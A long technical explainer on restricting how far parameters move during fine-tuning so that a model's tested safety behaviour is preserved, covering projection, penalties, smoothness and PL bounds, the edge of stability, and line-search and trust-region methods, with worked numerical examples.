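# Limiting Parameter Updates During Training as a Safety Measure

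## What it means to limit a model's updates

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes. Limiting parameter updates means restricting how far training can move these numbers, either in a single step or over a whole run. Engineers have long used such limits to keep training numerically stable. Developers can also use them as a safety measure when they further train a model whose behaviour they have tested and accepted, restricting how far the parameters move to preserve that behaviour.

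The need to limit updates comes mostly from fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a narrower dataset. Developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests, and other people then fine-tune it for coding or mathematics. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that this can break the refusals even when the new data contains nothing malicious. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) opens with a model that lost its guardrails after fine-tuning on maths problems. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) treats the finding as established and lists several methods that restrict updates in response.

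### Parameters, loss and one training step

Write θ for all the parameters together. The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly the model does on the training data, so lower is better. Its gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. One step of gradient descent moves the parameters the opposite way:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. The change −η∇L(θ) is the update, and the total change from the starting parameters θ₀ is the displacement, Δθ = θ − θ₀. "Distance" usually means the Euclidean norm ‖Δθ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Δθ.

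Two parameters are enough to see all of this. Take a model that outputs θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and start it at (0, 0). Train it on two examples: the input (1, 0) should give 3, and the input (0, 1) should give 4. With half the sum of squared errors as the loss,

L(θ) = ½(θ₁ − 3)² + ½(θ₂ − 4)²

which is 12.5 at the start. The gradient there is (−3, −4). With η = 0.1 the update is (0.3, 0.4), which has norm 0.5, and the loss falls to about 10.1. Later steps go in the same direction, each a tenth shorter than the one before, and the parameters approach (3, 4), where the loss is zero and the displacement has norm 5.

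Language models have billions of parameters, and developers usually train them with Adam. This optimiser rescales the gradient so that each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step, regardless of the gradient's size.

### Limits on a step and limits on the whole run

Suppose no update may be longer than 0.01. If every update has that length and they all point the same way, 100 of them move the parameters a distance of 1. If each points in an independent random direction, the updates partly cancel, so the typical distance after n updates is only 0.01√n, and moving a distance of 1 takes about 10,000 updates. The cap guarantees only that n updates move the parameters at most 0.01n, so limiting the total distance also requires limiting the number of updates.

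Real training runs vary a good deal in where they fall between these two cases. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) tracks pre-trained image networks as their training resumes, and fits the squared displacement after k steps to a power of k. An independent random walk would give an exponent of 1, and a straight line would give 2. *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (2024) finds that the training paths of ResNet50, an image classifier, are much more directional than random walks.

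*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports the opposite for one layer of OpenCoder, a language model for code, where successive steps partly cancelled. The step size was 0.0003, so 1,000 independent steps would move a parameter by about 0.0095. The measured movement was 0.51 to 0.67 times that. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the ratio was 0.65 early in training and 0.30 late, so the cancellation increased. The weights still ended up far from where they began. The norms of the three matrices grew by 81% to 89% over pretraining, so each matrix moved by at least 81% of its original norm.

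None of these runs involved fine-tuning a safety-trained language model, and a small dataset whose batches all push the parameters in the same direction could well produce something closer to the straight line. A guarantee requires either assuming the straight line or capping the total displacement directly.

### Hard limits and penalties

A hard limit is one that training cannot exceed. Clipping is the usual hard limit on a step: it shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold, which in plain gradient descent caps the length of the update. Projection does the same job for the displacement. After each update the algorithm checks whether the parameters have left a ball of radius γ around the start, and if so moves them back to its surface. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, do this separately for each layer, with the formula

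θ ← θ₀ + (θ − θ₀) / max(1, ‖θ − θ₀‖/γ)

Inside the ball, the divisor is 1, so the projection changes nothing. In the two-parameter example with γ = 1, training gets no further than (0.6, 0.8), however long it runs. The projection comes after the update, so it works with any optimiser.

A penalty instead adds a term to the loss that grows with distance from the starting parameters θ₀, so training minimises L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖². With λ = 1, the example settles at (1.5, 2), a distance of 2.5 from the start. Multiplying the training loss by ten while keeping λ = 1 increases that distance to about 4.5, because the penalty is now weaker relative to the loss.

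For convex problems (roughly, those whose loss is a single bowl), every hard limit has some penalty coefficient that gives the same answer. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a non-convex example where this fails. They minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. With a penalty c·sin x instead of the limit, the minimum is always at an end of the interval, so no coefficient gives arcsin ε. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which violates the limit. For c above 1 it is at 0, which satisfies the limit by more than necessary and gives the worst possible value of the objective.

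Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit on unsafe responses helps accountability, because raising it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning, even though the model may then produce a few unsafe responses in exchange for a small gain in helpfulness.

The match between penalties and limits also assumes that training reaches a minimum of the penalised loss. Gouk and colleagues point out that people usually stop earlier, when accuracy levels off. In their image experiments, many of the projected layers finished exactly on the limit, while the penalty enforced no comparable limit. Projection also gave better accuracy than a penalty on the same Euclidean distance for six of the seven datasets on which they fine-tuned ResNet-101, a larger image classifier, but this result concerns accuracy, not safety. For language models, *Few Tokens, Big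 Leverage* (2026) describes the same dilemma under harmful fine-tuning with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved. Too weak a penalty lost the safety behaviour, and too strong a penalty kept the model from learning its task.

Weight decay, the most common penalty, shrinks the parameters towards zero rather than towards the starting model. *Improving Deep Learning Optimization through Constrained Parameter Regularization* (Franke, Koehler and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with an upper bound on the norm of each parameter matrix. This bound doesn't keep a matrix close to its starting values either, because the matrix can move by up to twice its norm while its norm stays the same.

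### What "safe" refers to

Papers on this subject use the word "safe" for three different things, and only one of them has to do with harm.

"Safe" often means that training does not diverge. With η = 3 in the two-parameter example, the first step overshoots to (9, 12), and the loss quadruples at every step, from 12.5 to 50 to 200 and so on. *Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking* (R and Frochte, 2026) presents a safeguard against such divergence. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, ordinary Adam diverged on the first step for any learning rate of 0.1 or more. With the paper's cap on the learning rate, test accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.83 for requested rates from 0.001 to 3.0. On a news-classification task, though, a capped run at an aggressive rate avoided divergence but did no better than chance, so a run can be "safe" in this sense without the model learning anything.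 *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) uses "safe radius" in the same sense, for a bound on the step that shrinks as the model's raw output scores move further apart. In its worked figures, the radius falls from about 3.14 to 0.10 as the separation grows from 1 to 30.

Under a stricter definition, an update must never make the training objective worse. *Universal Majorization-Minimization Algorithms* (Streeter, 2023) describes SafeRate, an algorithm that computes a learning rate at each step that provably does not increase the training loss. In *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) apply the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They choose step sizes so that, with high probability, each new policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) performs at least as well as the last. If the initial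 policy is safe, they argue, all the later ones will be too. This depends on their assumption that the reward captures every kind of damage, which may be reasonable for a robot that loses reward whenever it breaks something but is false for a language model fine-tuned on maths problems, because its loss contains no information about refusals.

In the sense that concerns harm, limiting a model's updates means ensuring that training preserves a safety property, which is a stated, measurable requirement on behaviour, such as a maximum rate of compliance with harmful requests. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely. Let φ score the model's behaviour on an example, with lower scores better. A method of updating is δ-safe if, for every possible new dataset, including one that an attacker has chosen, the average of φ after the update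 is at most δ.

A model can violate a safety property even when training is stable and the loss is falling. In the two-parameter example, suppose safety requires the output for the input (1, 1) to stay below 5. That output starts at 0. With η = 0.1, training is stable and the loss falls at every step, but the output passes 5 at step 12 on its way to 7. The training examples never included the input (1, 1), so the violation did not affect the loss.

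### The argument from staying close

The case for limiting updates as a safety measure rests on four premises:

1. The starting model has the safety property, with some margin to spare.
2. Within a stated region of parameters around the starting model, the property changes by less than that margin.
3. Training stays inside the region.
4. The region leaves enough room to learn the new task.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that the trained model is safe. Premise 4 is not needed for safety, but without it there is no reason to train. The argument is valid, so any dispute must be about whether the premises hold for a particular model and limit. If the region is a ball, projection guarantees premise 3. A penalty does not guarantee it, and a cap on the size of each step does so only if the number of steps is also capped.

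In the simplest case, two numbers determine the size of the region. Suppose that a safety score, such as the fraction of harmful requests the model refuses, changes by at most K per unit of distance, and that the starting model exceeds the required score by a margin m. Moving the parameters a distance r can lower the score by at most Kr, so the score stays above the requirement as long as r is less than m/K, the safe radius. For example, if a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, the requirement is 85%, and K = 2, then m = 0.1 and the safe radius is 0.05. Updates of length 0.01 could cover that distance in five steps if they all point in the same direction, but would typically take about 25 if their directions are random.

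The formula uses K, which describes the worst direction, and ignores the direction in which a task actually moves the parameters. In the two-parameter example, the output for (1, 1) can change by at most √2 per unit of distance and the margin is 5, so the safe radius is about 3.5. The task's solution lies at a distance of 5, so training inside the ball has to stop at a loss of about 1.1 instead of 0. That limit is reasonable, since the full solution violates the property. But if the targets had been 4 and −4, training would have moved θ₁ up and θ₂ down by equal amounts, and the output for (1, 1) would have stayed at 0. The same ball would then have blocked about the last third of the path for no gain in safety.

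For a real network, K is not given. Chen and colleagues prove essentially the m/K bound for language models: the safety gap after fine-tuning is at most the starting gap plus the radius times a constant. They define the gap as excess loss on safety data, so the theorem bounds a loss, not refusals. They assume the constant exists but do not measure it. It also depends on the radius, since a larger ball may include points where the score changes faster. In their experiments on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, a tighter limit left a smaller safety gap. This evidence is weakened because the "safety" data was Orca, a general instruction dataset, and because they enforced the limit with a penalty, which did not cap the distance.

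If usefulness does not matter, never updating the model is an easy way to satisfy premises 1 to 3, though it fails premise 4 completely. The region then consists of the starting point alone, so the property does not change there and training certainly stays inside. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that this do-nothing method meets their definition whenever the starting model does.

Less extreme limits can also fail premise 4. Gouk and colleagues found that their image networks could not fit the new task when the radius was very small, and Chen and colleagues found that restricting the parameters limited capability more than mixing safety data into the fine-tuning did. Their theorem guarantees some improvement on the task inside the ball, but the proof requires the ball to contain a gradient step whose length depends on the task's gradient and curvature (how fast that gradient changes).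 If the radius is smaller than that step, the guaranteed improvement may not be achievable.

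## Step sizes limited by curvature

The length of the gradient step in Chen and colleagues' theorem depends on curvature, which is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move. The gradient gives the slope only at the current parameters, so a step that is too long can increase the loss. If developers know how fast the slope can change, they can choose a step size that never raises the training loss. From that they can work out how far a run can move the parameters, which bears on premise 3, that training stays inside the region.

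### Smoothness and the descent lemma

Write f for the loss, since L is by convention the smoothness constant. A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

‖∇f(θ) − ∇f(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′

Now take a step d from θ. At a distance s along it, the gradient differs from the starting gradient by at most Ls. Adding up these differences over the whole step gives at most (L/2)‖d‖², so

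f(θ + d) ≤ f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·d + (L/2)‖d‖²

Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas (2019), in *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow*, build most of their results on this inequality. Its right-hand side is a majorizer, meaning a function that is never below the loss and equals it at the current parameters. Substituting the gradient descent update, d = −η∇f(θ), gives the descent lemma:

f(θ_new) ≤ f(θ) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(θ)‖²

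The bracket is positive for any η below 2/L, so every such step lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero. The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇f(θ)‖²/(2L).

A one-dimensional example shows what happens on either side of the threshold. Let f(x) = 5x², whose second derivative is 10 everywhere, so L = 10 and the threshold is 0.2. The gradient is 10x, and each step multiplies x by 1 − 10η. Starting from x = 1:

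| η | Multiplier | x at the start and after 1, 2 and 3 steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | 5, 1.25, 0.31, 0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | 5, 11.25, 25.3, 57.0 |

The first run lands on the minimum, the second overshoots but converges, and the third diverges. At exactly 0.2, x would jump between 1 and −1 forever. The two-parameter example diverged at η = 3 for the same reason. Its curvature is 1 in every direction, so its threshold is 2.

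With many parameters, the most sharply curved direction limits the step size for all of them. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a quadratic whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. Gradient descent converges in both directions at a step size of η = 0.09, but at η = 0.11 it diverges, though only in the sharper direction. The paper uses "sharpness" to mean the largest curvature, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives).

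The descent lemma applies only to the training loss. In the two-parameter example with η = 0.1, every step satisfied the lemma, but the model still violated its safety property at step 12. A safety score also has its own curvature, which may differ from that of the loss.

### What holds without convexity

The lemma does not require a convex loss, and adding it up over a run gives the standard guarantee for non-convex training. With η = 1/L, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L). The total drop over T steps cannot exceed f₀ − f*, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The smallest squared gradient among those T steps is therefore at most

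2L(f₀ − f*)/T

With L = 10 and f₀ − f* = 5, a run of 10,000 steps must include a point where the squared gradient norm is at most 0.01, so the norm is at most 0.1. Reducing the norm to 0.01 could take a million steps.

A small gradient means the parameters are near a stationary point, which may be a poor one. For example, f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼(y² − 1)² has its lowest value, 0, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Gradient descent from (1, 0) never changes y, because the slope in the y direction is zero wherever y = 0. It converges to (0, 0), where the gradient is zero but the loss is ¼. Noise would usually push a real run off such a point, though the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes.

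A more basic problem is that neural networks have no single L. Streeter states plainly that their losses are neither convex nor smooth in this sense. *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma* proves the point for a very simple class of models: this 2025 paper shows that even linear networks with two layers have no finite smoothness constant. The smallest such network multiplies its input by a and then by b. Trained to output 1 for the input 1, it has the loss

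f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

which is zero wherever ab = 1. At such a point the sharpness is a² + b². That is 2 at (1, 1) but about 10,000 at (0.01, 100), although both points fit the data perfectly. A step size of 0.5 is safe near the first and 2,500 times too large near the second.

A proof needs a bound on curvature only in the part of parameter space that training visits. Some algorithms don't need to know the curvature bound L in advance because they compute a safe step size as they go.

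### How far the parameters can travel

The descent lemma also limits displacement. If η is at most 1/L, the factor 1 − Lη/2 is at least ½, so each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇f‖². The update has length η‖∇f‖, so this drop equals the squared length of the update divided by 2η. Long updates therefore use up a lot of loss, and only f₀ − f* is available. Over T steps the squared lengths add up to at most 2η(f₀ − f*). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of T lengths is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares, and so

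‖θ_T − θ₀‖ ≤ √(2ηT(f₀ − f*))

This bound improves on a plain cap on each step, which lets the distance grow in proportion to T. Here the distance grows at most as √T, even if every update points the same way. The bound is also smaller when the model already does well on the new task, because f₀ − f* is then small.

The bound still grows without limit as the number of steps T increases, and it is often loose. For 5x² with η = 0.1, starting at x = 1, it equals √T. This is exact after one step, but after 10,000 steps the bound is 100 while the true displacement is 1. A developer relying on the bound to keep a run inside a safe radius r would have to stop after r²/(2η(f₀ − f*)) steps. That is 12 steps for the radius of 0.05 from the refusal example, with a loss gap f₀ − f* of 1 and η = 0.0001.

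Removing T from the bound takes a further assumption, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality. It holds with constant μ > 0 if

‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(θ) − f*)

so that the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its lowest value. This rules out saddle points and poor local minima. Polyak introduced the condition in 1963, and Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, made it a common tool in machine learning. Combined with the descent lemma at η = 1/L, it means that every step removes at least a fraction μ/L of the remaining excess loss, with no need for convexity.

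Fast convergence implies a short path. The proof is easiest for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, in which the parameters move at speed ‖∇f‖. Gupta and colleagues follow the quantity ε = √(f − f*) over time. By the chain rule it falls at the rate ‖∇f‖²/(2ε). The PL inequality makes ε at most ‖∇f‖/√(2μ), so the rate is at least √(μ/2)·‖∇f‖, which is √(μ/2) times the speed. Over the whole run ε can fall by at most √(f₀ − f*), and dividing by √(μ/2) gives

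path length ≤ √(2(f₀ − f*)/μ)

The bound on the distance traveled by gradient flow is √(2(f₀ − f*)/μ). For gradient descent with η at most 1/L, the proven bound is twice as large, √(8(f₀ − f*)/μ). Neither bound depends on T, so both hold however long training continues. For 5x² starting from x = 1, μ is 10 and the gradient flow bound is 1, which is exactly the distance traveled.

The path can still be much longer than necessary. Gupta and colleagues bound the length of gradient flow's path at √(L/μ) times the distance to the nearest minimum, which is 1,000 times that distance when L is a million times μ. For convex quadratics, they reduce that factor to about 10. For general PL functions, they construct cases in which the parameters settle one coordinate at a time, so the path follows the edges of a cube instead of its shorter diagonal.

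*Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) assumes the inequality and smoothness only in a ball around the starting point. If the ball's radius is larger than the bound on path length, the parameters cannot leave the ball, because the inequality keeps their path shorter than the radius while they are inside it. Premise 3 needs this form of guarantee, which requires no projection and no limit on the number of steps, but does require knowing μ.

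### When the PL inequality is plausible

The two-layer example satisfies the PL inequality over most of its parameter space. The squared gradient norm is 2(a² + b²)f, so μ can be the smallest value of a² + b² in the region of interest. The inequality fails only around the origin, where both gradients vanish and the loss is ½.

*Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) generalises this using the tangent kernel. Each training example has a gradient of the model's output with respect to the parameters, and the tangent kernel is the matrix of dot products between these gradients. With squared loss, its smallest eigenvalue serves as μ. If the gradients for different examples are linearly independent, that eigenvalue is positive, and any remaining error produces a gradient that training can follow to reduce it. The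 two-layer example has only one training example, so its kernel is the single number a² + b².

Independence requires at least as many parameters as equations. With fewer parameters, the smallest eigenvalue is always zero and the inequality cannot hold for all possible training labels. Liu and colleagues argue that with many more parameters than equations, the inequality fails only near a small exceptional set. For very wide networks, they show that it holds with high probability in a ball around a random starting point, because the kernel there barely changes as the parameters move. The change shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width.

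Liu and colleagues count one equation per output, so fine-tuning on even a thousand examples can impose more constraints than a language model has parameters. A thousand answers of 500 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would give a model with 7 billion parameters 50 billion equations to satisfy. This count is crude, and language models do not train on squared loss. The wide-network theorem also assumes that training starts from random parameters, whereas fine-tuning starts from parameters already shaped by long training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that large models may look over-parameterised only until the loss gets low, and they propose a weaker condition that applies above some threshold of loss.

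Measurements suggest that the flow bound is too loose to be useful over a whole training run. *Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization* (2024) measured the μ needed for a PL-type inequality to hold at every step and found values between about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. With μ = 10⁻⁸ and a loss gap of 1, the bound allows a path of about 14,000. Reducing this to the safe radius of 0.05 would require μ = 800. The required values were larger near the end of training, and the paper concludes that the inequality may hold close to a solution but not globally.

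*Glocal Smoothness* (2025) and *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026), a retrospective on ten years of the inequality's use, also describe it as too strong to hold globally for neural networks but reasonable as a local model. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) proves a local version for networks of finite width, assuming that the tangent kernel changes slowly within the region. It presents this as one sufficient condition, not a general explanation of fast training. To rely on the path bound, a developer would have to establish μ throughout a ball around a particular fine-tuned model, and none of this work does that for a language model.

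### Clipping, relaxed smoothness and Adam

Unlike the descent lemma, gradient clipping requires no assumptions about the loss. It multiplies any gradient g longer than a threshold c by c/‖g‖, so in plain gradient descent no update is longer than ηc. With η = 0.01 and c = 1, this gives the cap of 0.01 per step used earlier.

*Gradient Clipping in Deep Learning* (Ramaswamy, 2023) also analyses adaptive clipping, a variant that makes the threshold proportional to the norm of the parameters. This limit is weaker because it allows longer updates as the parameters grow. If each update can be as long as 1% of the current norm, 100 updates can multiply the norm by 2.7. Ramaswamy notes that numerical stability is then no longer guaranteed.

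Clipping also suits losses whose curvature is greatest where they are steep. Relaxed smoothness describes this by letting the limit on curvature rise with the gradient:

curvature at θ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(θ)‖

The function x⁴ is not L-smooth for any L, because its second derivative, 12x², grows without limit. Yet 12x² is never more than 16 + |4x³|, so x⁴ meets the relaxed condition with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1. *Gluon* (2025), which studies optimisers for language models, derives from a layer-by-layer version of this condition an update of length

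‖∇f‖ / (L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖)

and *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the same rule. Where the gradient is small, this is close to an ordinary step with η = 1/L₀. Where it is large, the length levels off just below 1/L₁, much as if the algorithm had clipped it. For x⁴ at x = 10 the gradient is 4,000, and the rule moves x by just under 1. Plain gradient descent with η = 0.1 would move it by 400.

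The relaxed condition still fails for the two-layer example. The gradient is zero at every point where ab = 1, so the condition would cap the curvature there at L₀, but the curvature grows with a² + b², which can be arbitrarily large.

Adam limits each parameter's movement to roughly η per step by using two running averages, m of the parameter's gradient and v of the squared gradient. The parameter changes by about ηm/√v, and m/√v is close to 1 when the gradient is steady. With the usual averaging constants, 0.9 and 0.999, a single large gradient after a long run of tiny ones moves the parameter by about 3.2η. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no sequence of gradients can move it by more than about 7.3η in one step.

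Even with this limit on each parameter, the movements add up across the model. If every parameter of a 7-billion-parameter model moves by 0.00001, the Euclidean length of the update is about 0.84. Clipping the gradient beforehand does little to limit this length, because Adam divides out the gradient's scale. Clipping does keep an occasional extreme gradient from distorting Adam's averages, but the cap of ηc applies only to plain gradient descent.

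### The edge of stability

All the bounds derived from the descent lemma assume that the step size is small compared with one over the curvature. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues showed that ordinary training systematically breaks this assumption. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the whole training set, so that random sampling could not explain the result.

One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. At a very small step size, the sharpness rose almost continuously throughout training. At η = 0.01, it rose to 2/η = 200, the threshold at which gradient descent on a quadratic becomes unstable. The parameters then swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, by more each time, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. On a quadratic, gradient descent would have diverged from there, but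 the network recovered. Its loss kept falling over long stretches, though it often rose from one step to the next, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. They found it in eleven image networks, with two losses, and in a transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained on text from Wikipedia. In another run, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near 300. Training evidently tends towards sharper regions, and the step size limits how sharp those regions can be. A developer who lowers the step size out of caution may therefore allow the parameters to move into regions of higher curvature.

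A step size can be made small enough to avoid the edge, but training then takes many more steps. For VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness along the gradient-flow path rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would require η under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas training with η = 0.16 finished in 329. The displacement bounds need η to be at most 1/L, half that limit, which doubles the number of steps. Recomputing the step size as one over the current sharpness lowered the loss at every step, but training was slower than with a fixed step size based on the initial sharpness.

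The two-layer example shows how this can invalidate a distance guarantee. Suppose training starts at a = 0.21 and b = 5, where the loss is 0.00125, the sharpness is about 25, and a point of zero loss lies only 0.01 away. Gradient flow goes almost straight to that point, and its path bound is 0.01. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20, so gradient descent is unstable at the start. The value of a swings more and more widely, and the loss reaches 8.4 at step 12. The curvature drops as b falls, and by step 20 the run has settled near a = 0.28 and b = 3.57, where the sharpness is about 13. The parameters have moved 1.43, while the formula √(2ηT(f₀ − f*)) gives a bound of 0.07 for those 20 steps. The instability can't be detected from the final loss, which is almost zero.

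In this example, the optimizer jumps to a flatter region once and stays there because nothing raises the sharpness again. The sharpness does rise again in the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained, and they suggest that the edge of stability may be an endless series of much smaller jumps.

In their experiments, sharpening was weaker in wider networks, in shallower networks and on easier tasks. Under one way of scaling the parameters, it disappears as the width goes to infinity, which is also the setting where the PL inequality is easiest to prove. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the sharpness typically dropped at the end of training. None of the runs fine-tuned a safety-trained language model. A short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate might never get near the edge of stability, but a developer would have to measure the sharpness to know.

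### Why training recovers

Cohen and colleagues could not explain why the sharpness rises or why gradient descent does not diverge at the threshold. Damian and colleagues proposed a widely cited answer to the second question, which they called self-stabilisation. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) summarises it. When the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the parameters oscillate along the sharpest direction, reversing at every step. The curvature varies along the way, so the effects of successive swings do not cancel, and the parameters drift slowly towards lower sharpness. The two-layer example works the same way. Each update changes b by −η times the error times a, and a is large exactly when the error is positive, so b falls over each pair of steps.

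Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, proved why gradient descent on a simple function finishes with a sharpness just below 2/η. More recent work tries to describe whole training runs. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) gives coupled equations for the sharpness and the size of the oscillation, and finds that they balance at a sharpness of exactly 2/η. The faster the network would otherwise sharpen, the larger the oscillation needed to keep the sharpness there. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives a continuous-time model that reproduces both the loss spikes and the rise and fall of the sharpness. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the 2/η threshold using a function of two consecutive parameter settings. The function's stationarity condition is the gradient descent update, and the threshold follows from how that condition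 changes between steps.

With the small random batches normally used in fine-tuning, the full-batch sharpness settles below 2/η. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), Andreyev and Beneventano found in 2025 that the quantity that reaches this threshold is instead the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches. The 2026 paper proposes a mechanism for the gap between this quantity and the full-batch sharpness, and *Stochastic learning flow* also attributes the lower sharpness to batch noise. The lower sharpness does not restore the descent lemma's guarantee that the loss will fall. Cohen and colleagues found that updates from random batches sometimes raised the expected training loss when a smaller step from the same point would have consistently lowered it.

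The threshold also depends on the optimiser. For full-batch Adam with standard settings, *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) gives a threshold of about 38/η, where the sharpness accounts for Adam's rescaling of each parameter. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a general correction term that depends on how an optimiser filters its past gradients.

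These accounts explain why the training loss keeps falling, but none of them replaces the displacement bounds that no longer hold. A hard cap on update length with a fixed number of steps still limits how far the parameters can move at the edge of stability, and so does projection onto a ball. Neither method depends on the curvature of the loss.

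## Upper bounds on the loss computed during training

The descent lemma gives a safe step size only if the smoothness constant L is known, and a neural network has no single L. Some optimisers therefore try a step, measure the loss, and undo the step if the loss is too high. Others first compute an upper bound on the loss that holds for a range of step sizes, then choose a step from that range. Both methods prevent the training loss from rising from one step to the next, and a developer could apply them to a loss that measures safety.

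### Backtracking line search

Backtracking line search starts each step with a large step size η and halves it until

f(θ − η∇f(θ)) ≤ f(θ) − (η/2)‖∇f(θ)‖²

The slope alone predicts a drop of η‖∇f‖², so this condition asks for half the predicted drop. For the loss 5x² at x = 1, the gradient is 10 and the search goes as follows:

| η | New x | New loss | Highest loss allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
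| 1 | −9 | 405 | −45 | reject |
| 0.5 | −4 | 80 | −20 | reject |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | 11.25 | −7.5 | reject |
| 0.125 | −0.25 | 0.31 | −1.25 | reject |
| 0.0625 | 0.375 | 0.70 | 1.875 | accept |

The search rejects a step size of 0.125 even though it would cut the loss from 5 to 0.31. Versions that require a smaller fraction of the predicted drop would accept it. If the loss is L-smooth, the descent lemma guarantees that the condition holds once η is at most 1/L, so the halving always ends, even if L is unknown.

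The check also restores the displacement bound √(2ηT(f₀ − f*)), which failed at the edge of stability. The bound requires only that each step lower the loss by at least its squared length divided by 2η. Every accepted step does this, so the bound holds with η set to the largest accepted step size. In the two-layer example, gradient descent with η = 0.1 moved 1.43. A line search that begins each step at 0.1 rejects 0.1 and 0.05, accepts 0.025, and settles about 0.01 from the starting point.

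*AutoGD* (Surjanovic, Bouchard-Côté and Campbell, 2025) describes a related method that determines at each step whether to raise or lower the learning rate. The paper proves that, for a broad class of functions, this method matches the best convergence rate of gradient descent up to a constant, even when the smoothness constants are unknown.

### Trust regions

Line search adjusts only the length of a step. The classical trust-region method also chooses the direction, using a quadratic model of the loss built from the gradient and the Hessian H:

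m(d) = f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·d + ½dᵀHd

The algorithm finds the step d that minimises m within a ball of radius R around the current parameters, then measures the true loss there and computes the ratio of actual to predicted decrease:

ρ = (f(θ) − f(θ + d)) / (m(0) − m(d))

A ratio ρ near 1 means the model predicted the loss well. *Trust-Region Newton-CG with Strong Second-Order Complexity Guarantees for Nonconvex Optimization* (Curtis, Robinson and colleagues, 2019) analyses a version of the algorithm that accepts the step if ρ reaches a small positive threshold. It then enlarges the radius if the step used most of it, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If ρ is below the threshold, the algorithm leaves the parameters unchanged and sets the new radius to a fixed fraction of the rejected step's length.

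The method can be illustrated on the function ½x² + ¼(y² − 1)², starting from the saddle (0, 0) where gradient descent stalled. The curvature there is 1 in the x direction and −1 in the y direction, so the model is ¼ + ½x² − ½y². With R = 2, the model's lowest point in the ball is (0, 2), with a predicted drop of 2. The true loss at (0, 2) is 2.25, so the loss would rise by 2 and ρ = −1. The algorithm rejects the step and halves the radius. With R = 1, it tries (0, 1), where the predicted drop is 0.5 and the actual drop is 0.25. This gives ρ = 0.5, so the algorithm accepts the step, which brings the parameters to a minimum.

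A trust-region algorithm that accepts any step that lowers the loss can fail to converge. Rieussec and Bastin (2026), in *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I*, cite a one-dimensional example by Yuan in which such an algorithm cycles among three points, two of which are not stationary. They also show that the usual worst-case guarantee holds for any rule that shrinks the radius after failed steps, limits its growth after successful ones, and keeps it from becoming too small relative to the gradient.

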